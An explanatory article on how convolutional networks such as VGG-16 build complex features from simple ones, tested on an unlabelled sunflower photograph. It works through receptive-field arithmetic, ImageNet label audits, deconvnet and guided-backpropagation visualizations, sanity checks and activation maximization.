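# How convolutional networks combine simple features into complex ones, tested on a flower they were never trained to name

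## Convolutional layers, and what it means that a network never saw a sunflower

A convolutional neural network is a program that analyses images by passing them through a stack of layers. Each layer compares small patches of its input with patterns that the network learned from examples, and passes the results to the next layer. Kunihiko Fukushima built a forerunner with untrained weights in 1969, and by 1989 Yann LeCun's group had trained whole networks of this kind from data. They became the standard tool of computer vision after 2012, when AlexNet reached an error rate of 16% in the yearly ImageNet competition, against 26% for the next best entry. Newer designs, especially transformers, have since replaced them in some uses.

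In the usual account, a convolutional network builds its features in steps, where a feature is any pattern that some part of the network responds to. The first layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and curves, and the last ones to pieces of objects such as wheels, eyes or petals. Each step, called composition, builds a feature from a particular arrangement of features in the layer below. This is the hardest part of the account to verify, because a network could respond to petals without having built its petal feature from anything a person would recognize as part of a petal.

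One way to test whether a network combines simple features into complex ones is to show it an object it has no name for. Many of the best-studied networks learned from ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, none of which is sunflower. Yet petals, yellow surfaces and round centres all occur in photographs of other things. If petal-like features learned from those photographs also respond to a sunflower's petals, and later layers can use them, that is evidence of composition. Its strength depends on what a layer can compute and on how unfamiliar the sunflower really was.

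### What one layer computes

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, often three pixels by three, that slides across those grids. At every position the network multiplies each weight by the number under it, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias.

Suppose a grey picture has brightness values from 0 to 1, and a 3 × 3 filter has 1s in its left column, 0s in the middle and −1s in the right. The filter multiplies each brightness value by the number in the matching position and adds the products. Over a patch that is bright on the left (0.9) and dark on the right (0.1), the sum is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4, and a bias of −0.5 brings it to 1.9. Over an evenly lit patch, the products cancel and the result is −0.5. If the dark side is on the left, the result is −2.9. The network then applies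 ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. After ReLU, this filter gives a positive value at edges with their bright side on the left, and zero on flat areas and at reversed edges.

A unit, which many authors call a channel, is one learned filter applied at every position of the image. Its feature map is the grid of values it produces across an image.

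From the second layer on, the input is the stack of feature maps from the layer below. Write h(c, x, y) for the value of unit c in that lower layer at position (x, y). The value of unit k one layer up is then

a(k, x, y) = ReLU( b(k) + Σ w(k, c, i, j) · h(c, x + i, y + j) )

where b(k) is the bias of unit k, and the sum runs over every unit c in the layer below and, for a three-by-three window, over i and j from −1 to 1. The weights w do not depend on x or y, so a unit responds to the same pattern wherever it falls in the picture, apart from effects at the border.

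The sum can combine features from the layer below. It includes all the units in that layer, with a separate weight for each position in the window, so a unit can respond to one feature positioned above another. A negative weight lets an unwanted feature reduce the total. Researchers have to trace the trained weights to check whether they form such arrangements.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a network simple enough to work through by hand. The network, later known as VGG-16, takes images 224 pixels on a side and has thirteen convolutional layers, all with three-by-three filters. Each of the 64 units in the first layer has 27 weights, nine for each colour. A unit in the second layer has 576, nine for each of the first layer's 64 feature maps, and a unit in the last convolutional layer has 4,608.

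Without ReLU, two layers of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum over a slightly larger window, so stacking them would do nothing that one wider filter couldn't. Simonyan and Zisserman compared a thirteen-layer network with a shallower one in which a single five-by-five layer replaced each pair of three-by-three layers. The single layer covers the same patch as the pair but applies ReLU once instead of twice. The shallower network's top-1 error, the share of pictures for which its first guess is wrong, was 7% higher. Building patterns up in small steps evidently helps, though we can't tell from an error rate which patterns the steps build.

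VGG-16 also has five pooling steps, one after each group of two or three convolutional layers. Pooling divides a feature map into two-by-two blocks and keeps only the largest value in each, which halves the map's width and height. The result still shows that a pattern occurred somewhere in the block, but not exactly where. After the fifth step, each map is 7 by 7 positions. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit uses all the values from the previous layer, turn these maps into 1,000 scores. Finally, the softmax operation converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

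### How much of the picture one value depends on

A value in the second layer depends on a three-by-three window of the first, and each value in that window depends on a three-by-three window of pixels. The pixel windows overlap, so together they cover a five-by-five patch of the input, which is the second-layer value's receptive field. The term comes from neurophysiology, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses it more broadly, for all the elements of any earlier layer that may affect the value.

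Pooling makes the field grow faster. Neighbouring values in a pooled map stand for places two pixels apart in the photograph, so the next three-by-three filter reaches twice as far. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived a general formula for the width r of the field after L layers:

r = 1 + Σ (k(l) − 1) · s(1) · s(2) · … · s(l − 1), for l from 1 to L

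Here k(l) is the width of the window in layer l, and s is a layer's stride, the number of positions by which its window moves at each step. Every layer adds its window width less one, multiplied by all the strides before it. In VGG-16 a convolution has width 3 and stride 1, and pooling has width 2 and stride 2. The first two convolutions add 2 pixels each, which makes 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The first pooling step adds 1 and doubles the spacing, so the next two convolutions add 4 each, and the field reaches 14. The same steps carried through to the last convolutional layer give these figures, with layer names that state first the group and then the layer's place in it:

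| Layer | Receptive field, in pixels | Share of the picture's width | Pixels between neighbouring values | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 5 | 2% | 1 | 64 |
| conv2_2 | 14 | 6% | 2 | 128 |
| conv3_3 | 40 | 18% | 4 | 256 |
| conv4_3 | 92 | 41% | 8 | 512 |
| conv5_3 | 196 | 88% | 16 | 512 |

The fifth pooling step brings the field to 212 pixels, which agrees with the figure that Araujo and colleagues computed with their own software.

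The layer at which a whole petal first fits in the field depends on the petal's size in the photograph. Suppose a sunflower head is 180 pixels across, with a central disk of 80 pixels and petals 50 pixels long and about 16 wide. At conv2_2, a value can depend on a stretch of petal edge or a bit of petal surface. At conv3_3, the field holds most of a petal, or the base of one with some of the disk behind it. A whole petal first fits at conv4_1, where the field is 60 pixels wide. At conv4_3, the field is 92 pixels wide, enough for the disk or several neighbouring petals. The whole head fits only at conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, since the field at conv5_2 is 164 pixels wide.

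If the camera moves back until the head is 54 pixels across, the petals are 15 pixels long and fit within the receptive field at conv3_1. The entire head fits at conv4_1, which could barely hold one petal before. So it makes little sense to look for "the petal layer" of VGG-16. Training mixes the sizes further. In one of their training schemes, Simonyan and Zisserman randomly rescaled each picture so that its shorter side was between 256 and 512 pixels, then cut out a 224-pixel square. The same daisy could fill the square on one pass, while another pass could show only two of its petals and some grass.

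These widths are also upper limits. Pixels near the middle of a receptive field affect the value through more paths than pixels at the edge. In the five-by-five field of conv1_2, the middle pixel contributes through nine positions of the first layer, and a corner pixel through one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that in deep networks, influence falls off from the centre in roughly a bell curve, and only a fraction of the field matters in practice. A value in conv5_3 whose field spans the entire sunflower may therefore depend mostly on the disk.

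The arithmetic can rule out some claims about what a unit detects. A unit in conv2_2 cannot respond to a 50-pixel petal as a whole, even if a picture of what activates it looks like a petal, because nothing outside its 14-pixel-wide window can change its value. This argument is much weaker for later designs. Araujo and colleagues give receptive field sizes of 483 pixels for the final feature maps of ResNet-50 and 1,311 for those of Inception v3, both wider than the pictures those networks normally take in.

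### Three meanings of "never saw"

In the weakest sense, a network never saw a sunflower if the category had no label in training, which is enough to make it a held-out category. None of VGG-16's 1,000 outputs stands for sunflower, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so the network always classifies a photograph of a sunflower as something else. We can infer little from the wrong label alone about how well the underlying features responded.

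The sunflower qualifies in this sense because it is not among the 1,000 categories on ImageNet's *browse synsets* page. A synset is a set of synonyms in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet took its names. The page groups related categories. Daisy and yellow lady's slipper, an orchid, are listed together, followed by cliff and valley. Rapeseed, a crop with yellow flowers, is next to corn, and cardoon, a relative of the artichoke, is among the vegetables. Sunflower is also missing from the categories kept from the year before in an alphabetical list for the 2011 competition, where it would fall between sundial and swab.

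Flowers are scarce because ImageNet removed categories for 2011 that did not suit a new task, detecting objects within a picture. It gave plants as an example. The 2010 competition had more flowers, and a University of Tokyo page of classifier guesses on the 2010 categories includes dendrobium, bee orchid and lady's slipper. Birds are much more common in the current 1,000 categories, 59 of which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) placed in a bird group in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*.

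A stronger meaning is that no training picture contained a sunflower. This is probably false. ImageNet gives each picture one label. Volkov and colleagues explain that this label usually comes from the search query that retrieved the picture, and it may not match the most prominent object. A picture of a goldfinch feeding on a sunflower head is labeled "goldfinch". Bees and vases are also categories, and sunflowers probably appear in some of those pictures.

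A network can learn to detect sunflowers even if no training picture is labelled "sunflower". Training compares the network's output for each picture with the label and adjusts the weights that contributed to the error, including weights that respond to the background. If sunflowers appeared beside goldfinches often enough, a unit that responded to sunflowers would help predict "goldfinch", and training would tend to strengthen it.

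Several groups have audited ImageNet for pictures with more than one object. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes many pictures in which several objects are equally prominent. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), more than a fifth of the pictures examined contain objects from at least two categories, and in nearly a third of those, the official label doesn't match the object that human annotators thought was most likely the main one. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures, which are used for testing, and found that 33.3% had several labels. Earlier audits put the share between 11.0% and 21.6%. Much of the difference comes from how closely the annotators looked. Volkov's team began by marking every visible object, but stopped when the results came to depend on who was zooming in.

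None of these audits settles whether the network saw a sunflower in training, because they all count only objects from the 1,000 categories. An annotator who boxes a goldfinch has no category for the flower under it. In Volkov and colleagues' project, annotators marked 3.8% of the set, or about 1,900 pictures, as containing no ImageNet category at all. Some of those might be sunflowers, but the mark does not record what the picture shows. Their work also leaves out the training set, which is the set that matters here. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes a project that relabeled the training pictures by machine, giving each picture several labels with locations, but those labels also came from ImageNet's own categories.

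With 1.3 million training pictures, roughly 1,300 per category, the set probably includes some sunflowers, and some of them may be labeled daisy. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the validation labels incorrect and found that category names are a poor guide to what the folders contain. The "tiger cat" folder, for example, includes tigers. They used a detector that accepts written category names as prompts. It would not be hard to run a detector of that kind with the prompt "sunflower" on the training folders for daisy, bee, goldfinch and vase, then check the hits by eye.

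In the strongest sense, "never saw a sunflower" means that the training pictures contained none of a sunflower's parts, even in other objects. Nobody could claim this, and a test of composition does not need it, since its purpose is to find out whether parts learned elsewhere carry over to the sunflower. Daisies in the training set still complicate the test, because they belong to the same plant family as sunflowers and have the same plan, a ring of long petals around a disk of tiny florets. A network trained on daisies very likely has features that respond to petals. It may also have a unit for the entire daisy head, and if that unit responds to a sunflower, the network has recognized a familiar whole and need not have recombined any parts. Colour helps somewhat to distinguish these cases, since a unit that depends on white petals should respond weakly to yellow ones. A better control would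 be to train two networks, one with the daisy photographs and one without, and compare their responses to the same sunflower.

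## Visualizations computed from a sunflower photograph

The simplest way to see how a network responds to a sunflower is to pass one photograph through it and plot what each layer produces. This section uses VGG-16 and the picture from the receptive-field examples, which is 224 pixels wide with a 180-pixel flower head. The experiments behind the methods below used photographs of cats, dogs, birds and other subjects, so this section gives a procedure and some expectations for the sunflower, but no observed results.

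### Feature maps at three depths

In VGG-16, a feature map has 224 by 224 values at conv1_2, 56 by 56 at conv3_3 and 14 by 14 at conv5_3. When a map is plotted, zero is black and the highest value is white.

The flower would still be easy to recognize in the early maps. The edge filter from the earlier example gives positive values where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, so against a dark background its map would show a thin line along the right side of each upright petal. At conv3_3, the flower head spans 45 positions and a petal covers about 12 by 4. A unit that responds to fine grain might show a bright patch over the disk and little elsewhere. At conv5_3, the head is only 11 positions wide and a petal covers 3 by 1, so each map is a coarse grid, and most units would probably show a few bright squares on black.

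Plots like these can mislead because plotting software often stretches each map to its own maximum, which makes a unit that barely responds look as active as one that responds strongly. Dividing each value by that unit's highest value on ordinary ImageNet pictures corrects for this. A response of 3 is weak for a unit that reaches 60 on those pictures but strong for one that never exceeds 4. A bright square at conv5_3 is also a poor guide to location, because it may lie over a petal while its receptive field covers most of the flower.

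Among 512 units, a few of the late maps will look like petals by chance. Choosing units before looking at the sunflower, such as the conv5_3 units that respond most to daisies, and then checking only those is safer. Even then, the map shows only where a unit responded, not what it responded to.

### Projecting one unit back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tried to recover the pattern itself with a deconvnet, a method that runs the network's operations in reverse, from one activation back to the pixels. It needs no training of its own, because it reuses the weights of the network under study. For a conv5_3 unit and the sunflower, the steps are these:

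1. Run the photograph through the network. At each pooling step, record which position in every block held the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
2. Find the strongest value in the chosen unit's feature map. Keep it, and set every other value in the layer to zero.
3. Rectify: replace any negative numbers with zero.
4. Filter: apply the layer's own filters in transposed form, which gives an estimate of the activity in the layer below.
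5. On reaching a pooling step, unpool: put each value back at the position that the switch recorded, and fill the rest of the block with zeros.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 down to the pixels. From conv5_3 this takes thirteen filterings and four unpoolings.

Suppose a pooling block holds the values 0.2, 1.4, 0 and 0.7, with the 1.4 at the top right. In the forward pass, the network keeps 1.4 and the switch records "top right". If a value of 0.9 is later passed back to that block, the deconvnet writes 0.9 at the top right and zeros in the other three places.

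The transposed filter sends each value back along the weights that produced it. With R for the rectified signal in the upper layer and w for the same weights as before, the signal in unit c of the lower layer is

r(c, x, y) = Σ w(k, c, i, j) · R(k, x − i, y − j)

where the sum runs over all units k of the upper layer and all positions i and j in the window. The minus signs amount to flipping the filter vertically and horizontally. If the edge filter from the earlier example has a value of 1.9 at one position, the deconvnet draws a three-by-three patch there with 1.9 in the left column, 0 in the middle and −1.9 in the right. The patch is simply the filter multiplied by 1.9.

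The photograph affects only the strength of that patch. The same is true of any unit in conv1_2. Because no pooling step lies beneath that layer, each unit produces the same pattern for every photograph, only brighter or fainter. From conv2_1 upward, the visualization also uses the switches, so the pattern itself depends on the photograph.

### Three rules for the ReLU

Backpropagation is the standard way to send a signal backward through a network. Training uses it to work out how each weight contributed to an error. Applied to pixels, it gives the gradient, which is how much a unit's value would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that a deconvnet does almost the same calculation. Its transposed filters and switches match backpropagation exactly, and the two methods differ only at the ReLU.

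*Guided backpropagation*, a third method, comes from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) and combines both ReLU rules. Let y be the number that entered the ReLU when the photograph went up through the network, and R the number that arrives there on the way back:

- the plain gradient passes R on if y is positive
- the deconvnet passes R on if R is positive
- guided backpropagation passes R on if both are positive

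In all other cases the result is zero. Four combinations of signs cover every possibility:

| y (going up) | R (coming back) | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the deconvnet oddly sends a signal through a unit that was inactive on this photograph and contributed nothing to the activation being explained. The second row matters more for composition. Suppose leaf texture lowers the value of a petal unit through a negative weight. The plain gradient keeps that influence, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation delete it at the next ReLU, so their pictures leave out much of how features suppress a unit.

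The look of the pictures had a large influence on the choice of these rules. Zeiler and Fergus report in a footnote to the 2014 version of their paper that they also tried the plain gradient's rule and found the results much less clear. Plain gradients tend to look like noise. Guided backpropagation gives the sharpest images of the three and doesn't need switches, so *Striving for Simplicity* could apply it to a network without pooling. In that network, a deconvnet produced clean patterns for the first three layers without using a photograph, but no recognizable structure in higher layers.

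### Layers 1 to 5, and the grey square

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network with five convolutional layers on ImageNet. For randomly selected units in layers 2 to 5, they found each unit's nine strongest activations across the validation images. They projected each activation back to pixels and showed the result next to the image patch that caused it.

The first layer needed no projection because its filters apply directly to pixels and can be shown as small pictures. Most were striped patterns that respond to edges. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 to printed text and textures such as mesh. Layer 4 responded to features more specific to particular categories, such as dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to whole objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs. The nine patches for one layer-5 unit seemed to have little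 in common, but the projections highlighted the grass behind the objects.

Much of what people now say about edges, textures and parts comes from this sequence. It is consistent with each layer building on the one below, but it would also be consistent with a network whose layer-4 dog faces depended little on layer 3's textures, because the method shows one activation at a time, not the connections between features. The nine pictures are also only the ones that produced the strongest responses in a set of 50,000, so a unit that responds most strongly to dog faces may respond moderately to many other things.

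The pictures did help find faults. When Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to a copy of AlexNet, they saw that the first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. They also saw artefacts in layer 2, which they traced to the first layer's stride of 4. They cut the stride to 2 and the filter width from 11 pixels to 7. Top-5 error, the share of validation pictures whose correct label is not among the network's first five guesses, fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

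To check that the projections showed what the network had used, they slid a grey square across three test photographs. At every position they recorded the total activity in the strongest layer-5 feature map and the probability of the correct label. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the strongest map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced both the activity in that map and the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball stayed visible, the predicted label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the label depended most on a wheel. In the third photograph, of people with an Afghan hound, the strongest map responded to faces, but the label depended on the dog.

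Zeiler and Fergus took the drop in activity as confirmation of their other visualizations. The drop confirms that the unit depended on that region of the photograph, at least in these three cases. But a method that only copied the right part of the photograph would pass the same test, so the test can't confirm the detail that the visualizations show inside the region.

A second occlusion experiment tests more directly whether a layer represents parts of an object. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and recorded whether each value in a layer went up or down. They then measured how often the direction of change differed between pairs of dogs. At layer 5 the score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random places. Covering an eye therefore had a more consistent effect across dogs than covering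 random places, as one would expect if the layer represents eyes. At layer 7, which is fully connected, the difference was much smaller (0.068 to 0.069 against 0.073). The experiment used only five dogs, and the error margins for the nose and the random places overlap. The same test would work on five sunflowers, with one petal covered in each.

### Petals that come from the photograph

At every unpooling layer, the deconvnet uses switches recorded from the sunflower photograph, which encode where the flower's edges are. If the projection from a conv5_3 unit shows a ring of crisp yellow petals, some of that detail may therefore come from the switches, so the projection alone doesn't show that the unit detects petals.

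In VGG-16, the switches in the four pooling steps below conv5_3 record 1,505,280 positions for one picture, ten for every number in the photograph. Many of these positions are redundant, but together they could easily hold an outline of the flower. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) measured how much a second network could reconstruct when they gave it the switches along with the first network's output. Its error was 36% lower with the switches than with a record of which ReLUs had been active, and having both cut the error by a further 15%.

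Mahendran and Vedaldi also ran a more direct test on AlexNet. Keeping the switches and ReLU records from one photograph, they projected back from the most active unit, another random unit, and a random mixture of all units. The three pictures barely differed, especially near the top of the network. They concluded that such pictures reveal little about individual units, particularly in late layers.

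Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why this happens. They start with a single convolutional layer whose weights are random. Treat a small patch of the photograph as a list of numbers y, and each filter as a list w of the same length, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. On the way up, the ReLU silences every filter for which the weighted sum w·y is negative. On the way back, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that remain, with positive multipliers that have nothing to do with y. Averaged over many filters, each contributes

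E[ w · 1(w·y > 0) ] = (c / √(2π)) · y / |y|

where 1(w·y > 0) equals 1 for an active filter and 0 for a silent one, and |y| is the length of y. The part of w at right angles to y is positive as often as negative, so it cancels. The part along y is positive for every filter that survives, so it adds up. What comes back has the same pattern as the patch, although nobody trained the filters to detect anything. Overlapping patches then join into a picture of the original image.

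A deconvnet ignores which ReLUs were active in the forward pass, so in this simple network it returns noise. With pooling added, it recovers the image too, with some textured artefacts. An inactive filter outputs zero and is seldom the largest value in its pooling block, so the switches carry roughly the same information as the missing ReLU record. Recovery also depends on small filters. When Nie and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with a fully connected one, guided backpropagation gave a much poorer picture even with 70,000 units than it did with 64 convolutional filters.

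Nie and colleagues then tested VGG-16 itself on a photograph of a tabby cat. With random weights, both methods reproduced the cat in fine detail. With trained weights, they reproduced only part of the picture, because the trained filters had discarded patches that matched none of them. A random network would therefore probably produce more complete petals than a trained one. Training selects which patches survive, and Nie and colleagues found that this selection hardly depends on the class whose score they projected back. The selection also stayed the same when they altered a panda photograph very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of tall fur hat, although the plain gradient changed a great deal.

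Their argument for trained networks concerns class scores and rests partly on the weights of VGG-16's first fully connected layer. A conv5_3 unit sits below that layer, so the argument does not fully apply to it. Mahendran and Vedaldi's swap of one unit for another does apply, because they ran it at AlexNet's last pooling layer as well as at the top of the network.

### Randomizing the weights

If a picture explains what a network has learned, destroying what the network learned should change the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on an output. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output and working down. The plain gradient changed, and so did Grad-CAM, which adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional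 layer, each weighted by its effect on a class score. The guided backpropagation maps did not change, even when every weight was random, and to the eye they resembled the output of an ordinary edge detector, which requires no training.

A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. On handwritten digits, the guided backpropagation map changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit, and it looked plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

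*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested deconvnets, which Adebayo and colleagues had not, on networks including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The pictures were largely independent of the weights in later layers, as were those from guided backpropagation and several newer methods. This is a serious problem for studying composition, because a network would use those weights to combine petal edges into petals, and pictures that barely depend on them can't show how it does so.

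*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the pictures used. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, almost any method will mark that object, whatever the weights are. The study therefore used pictures with more than one object and networks trained to name only one of them. On these pictures, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, marking the object that determined the label and not the other. A single sunflower filling the frame is thus a bad test picture. Placing it beside an unrelated object, such as a cup, would at least give the maps from the trained and randomized networks a chance to differ.

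Mahendran and Vedaldi's results on unlabelled categories support the same conclusion. They used backward maps to cut out the main object in 4,276 ImageNet pictures from 445 categories, of which only 215 were among the 1,000 that their networks had learned to name. They scored each cut-out by its overlap with the true outline, meaning the area the two shared divided by the total area they covered. With AlexNet, the plain gradient scored 57% and a combined rule much like guided backpropagation scored 56%. The deconvnet scored 48%, barely above the 46% they got by assuming a blob in the middle of every picture. The first two methods would therefore probably separate a sunflower from its background quite well, whichever unit one started from, but the network wouldn't need a petal feature for that.

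Some of these maps do work for finding the object in a picture. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists high resolution as the main strength of deconvnets and guided backpropagation, but notes that both fail the sensitivity axiom, which requires a method to give some credit to any input whose change alters the output.

### Controls for the sunflower

Four controls would help separate the unit's contribution from the photograph's. Two test the projected picture, and two test the unit directly.

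| Control | Comparison | Result that supports a petal unit | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The same photograph projected through a trained and a random VGG-16 | Only the trained network keeps the petals and drops the leaves | Both pictures show the same things |
| Other units | Projections from several conv5_3 units at the same position | Petals fade for units that respond most to dogs or keyboards | Every unit gives petals |
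| Occluded petals | The unit's value with petals covered, and with an equal area of disk or leaf covered | A much larger drop for petals | Similar drops |
| Ablation | The unit's value with suspected petal-edge units switched off lower down, and with as many random units switched off | A much larger drop for the petal-edge units | Similar drops |

For the random-weight control, it makes sense to randomize one layer at a time, from conv5_3 downward, and note where the picture starts to change. The comparison should be numerical, because someone judging by eye can miss the change. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, some methods still showed a recognizable bird after the weights of several blocks had been randomized, although the correlation between the old and new maps, with signs included, had fallen to about zero.

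The other units have to share the chosen unit's position in the 14-by-14 grid. Otherwise the pictures will differ just because the receptive fields cover different parts of the flower. Going by Mahendran and Vedaldi's results, a deconvnet picture is more likely to fail this control than any other. A picture that fails is no evidence for or against the unit being a petal detector.

A test that covers the petals, runs the photograph again and reads the unit's value avoids the problem of image recovery, because it sends nothing backward. Suppose the value is 12 with the flower intact, 4 with the petals covered and 11 with an equal area of the disk covered. The unit evidently depends on something in the petals, though it could be the colour. Grey patches also add edges, which may excite or suppress the unit. Repeating the test with the petals blurred, with them recoloured white, and with a plain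 yellow ring replacing them would help to tell shape from colour.

The other controls can show that a late unit responds to petals, but only ablation directly tests whether it does so by way of simpler features. The test is to leave the photograph whole, set the feature maps of suspected petal-edge units in conv3_3 to zero, and measure how far the late unit's value falls. The trained weights can help identify which units to test. Zero may be an abnormal value for a unit that is active almost everywhere, so its average over many photographs is a sensible second choice. A small drop would also be hard to interpret, since several units may detect much the same edge and the remaining ones could make up for the loss. Switching them off as a group would help.

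In their ablation, Zeiler and Fergus removed whole layers and trained each reduced network from scratch. Without the two hidden fully connected layers, the error rose only slightly. Because a retrained network can learn to manage without the missing layers, the result shows how much the design needs them but little about what a given unit was doing in the original network.

### A network built so that its maps can be read

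Some researchers have changed the network instead of the method. In an ordinary convolutional network, unit 40 of one layer has no particular connection with unit 40 of the next, so nobody can follow a feature upward by leafing through the maps. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, designed a network called FA-CNN in which the numbering keeps its meaning from layer to layer. Layer L computes

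X(L) = ReLU( (1 − 1/L) · X(L − 1) + (1/L) · tanh( F(X(L − 1)) ) )

where X(L) is the stack of feature maps at layer L and F is the layer's block of learned operations. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each layer therefore keeps most of the previous map and adds a limited correction, which shrinks with depth. Farvardin and Chapman prove that, once the maps have the same size and a suitable scale, no value can change by more than 1/N from one layer to the next, where N is the number of layers. Their network has 24, so the limit is about 4% of the full range.

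In the last layer, each class has its own group of about six feature maps, and the class score is the average of all the values in that group. Grad-CAM weights each map by its effect on the class score. Here that effect is the same positive constant for every map in the group and zero for all others, so the weighted sum is the group's average. The last layer therefore provides the Grad-CAM maps directly, without a backward pass or a choice of ReLU rule. Since Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests, these maps are a better starting point than guided backpropagation.

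In a photograph of a stork, the averaged maps for "stork" were active over the grassy background in the early layers. This activity faded after layer 9, and from layer 12 on the maps agreed closely with Grad-CAM and were most active on the bird's head and upper legs. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the network reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a standard ResNet-18 with its usual training. Farvardin and Chapman also removed the pixels that the maps marked as unimportant to test whether the network stayed accurate. With few pixels removed, their maps did worse than slower methods that cover parts of the picture thousands of times, but with about half removed, the results were similar. Maps from layer 18 did worse than those from the last layer, so maps from different layers are not equally trustworthy, even though they change gradually through the network.

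This design is of limited use for the sunflower because every group of maps belongs to a label, and there is no sunflower label. If "daisy" were among the classes, the daisy maps might brighten over the petals at some depth, which would show how much the network treats a sunflower as a daisy, but they wouldn't isolate a petal feature that several flowers share. Farvardin and Chapman also built in the slow change from layer to layer, so it isn't evidence of whether VGG-16, which has no such constraint, builds its own features gradually.

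## Images synthesized to excite a unit

A deconvnet picture takes much of its detail from the photograph used to produce it. Activation maximization instead starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step until the picture strongly excites a chosen unit. Any petals that appear come from the network's weights or from the rules the researcher imposed on the picture.

### The objective and the loop

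The method searches for the picture x with the highest value of

a(x) − λ · R(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, usually averaged over its feature map. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the picture becomes less like a photograph, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

A course project from 2021, *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, reduces the search to a short loop. It uses VGG-19, a version of VGG-16 with three more convolutional layers:

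1. Fill a picture of 300 by 300 pixels with random colours, on a scale from −1 to 1.
2. Run it through the network as far as conv4_1, and average the feature map of unit 47.
3. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient of that average, and divide it by its standard deviation.
4. Add 0.1 times the result to the picture, and clip any value that falls outside the range from −1 to 1.
5. Go through steps 2 to 4 ten times in all.

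The program takes about a minute on a laptop. A pixel whose gradient stays at one standard deviation moves by 0.1 at each step, so ten steps take it across half its range. Step 2 averages over the feature map's 37 by 37 positions, each of which depends on a patch 68 pixels wide, and the average is highest if the preferred pattern fills every patch. A petal unit would therefore probably produce an image full of petals rather than a flower.

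This program has no penalty term, and clipping is its only constraint. Its author compared the result for another unit with the picture in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such images, and judged by eye that both showed the same feature. The small number of steps may have helped by leaving little time for noise to build up.

### What the penalty adds to the picture

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that without more constraints, longer searches usually fill the picture with noise and fine repetitive patterns that excite the unit strongly but do not occur in photographs. They don't fully understand why, but part of the cause seems to be pooling and strides larger than one, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

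Suppose a noisy picture gives an activation of 30 and a penalty of 50, while a picture with clear petals gives 20 and 10. The noisy picture scores higher when λ is 0.1 (25 to 19), but the picture with petals scores higher when λ is 0.5 (15 to 5). The network is the same in both cases, so the researcher's choice of λ determines whether the synthesized image shows petals.

Many penalties add up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) squared these differences in most of the experiments in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*. With squaring, a sharp edge from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but the same change spread over four steps of 0.25 adds only 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The squared penalty removes speckle but also softens real edges, including any petal edges the unit depends on. Without squaring, both edges would add the same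 amount, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that isolated spikes then appeared in their pictures.

A second kind of restraint shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly before each step, so only patterns that survive small movements build up. Olah and his co-authors ran 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%. They also represented the picture as a sum of waves and adjusted those instead of individual pixels, which reduced the fine patterns further.

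A third kind uses a model that has learned what photographs look like. It gives the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it can be unclear which details come from the network under study. For example, a model that has learned to draw flowers could add petals itself.

### From edges to objects in GoogLeNet

Olah and colleagues applied their method to GoogLeNet, also known as Inception V1, a network trained on ImageNet. Their pictures progress with depth from edges through textures, patterns and parts to whole objects. Zeiler and Fergus had described a similar order from deconvnet pictures, but the GoogLeNet images do not rely on switches recorded from a photograph.

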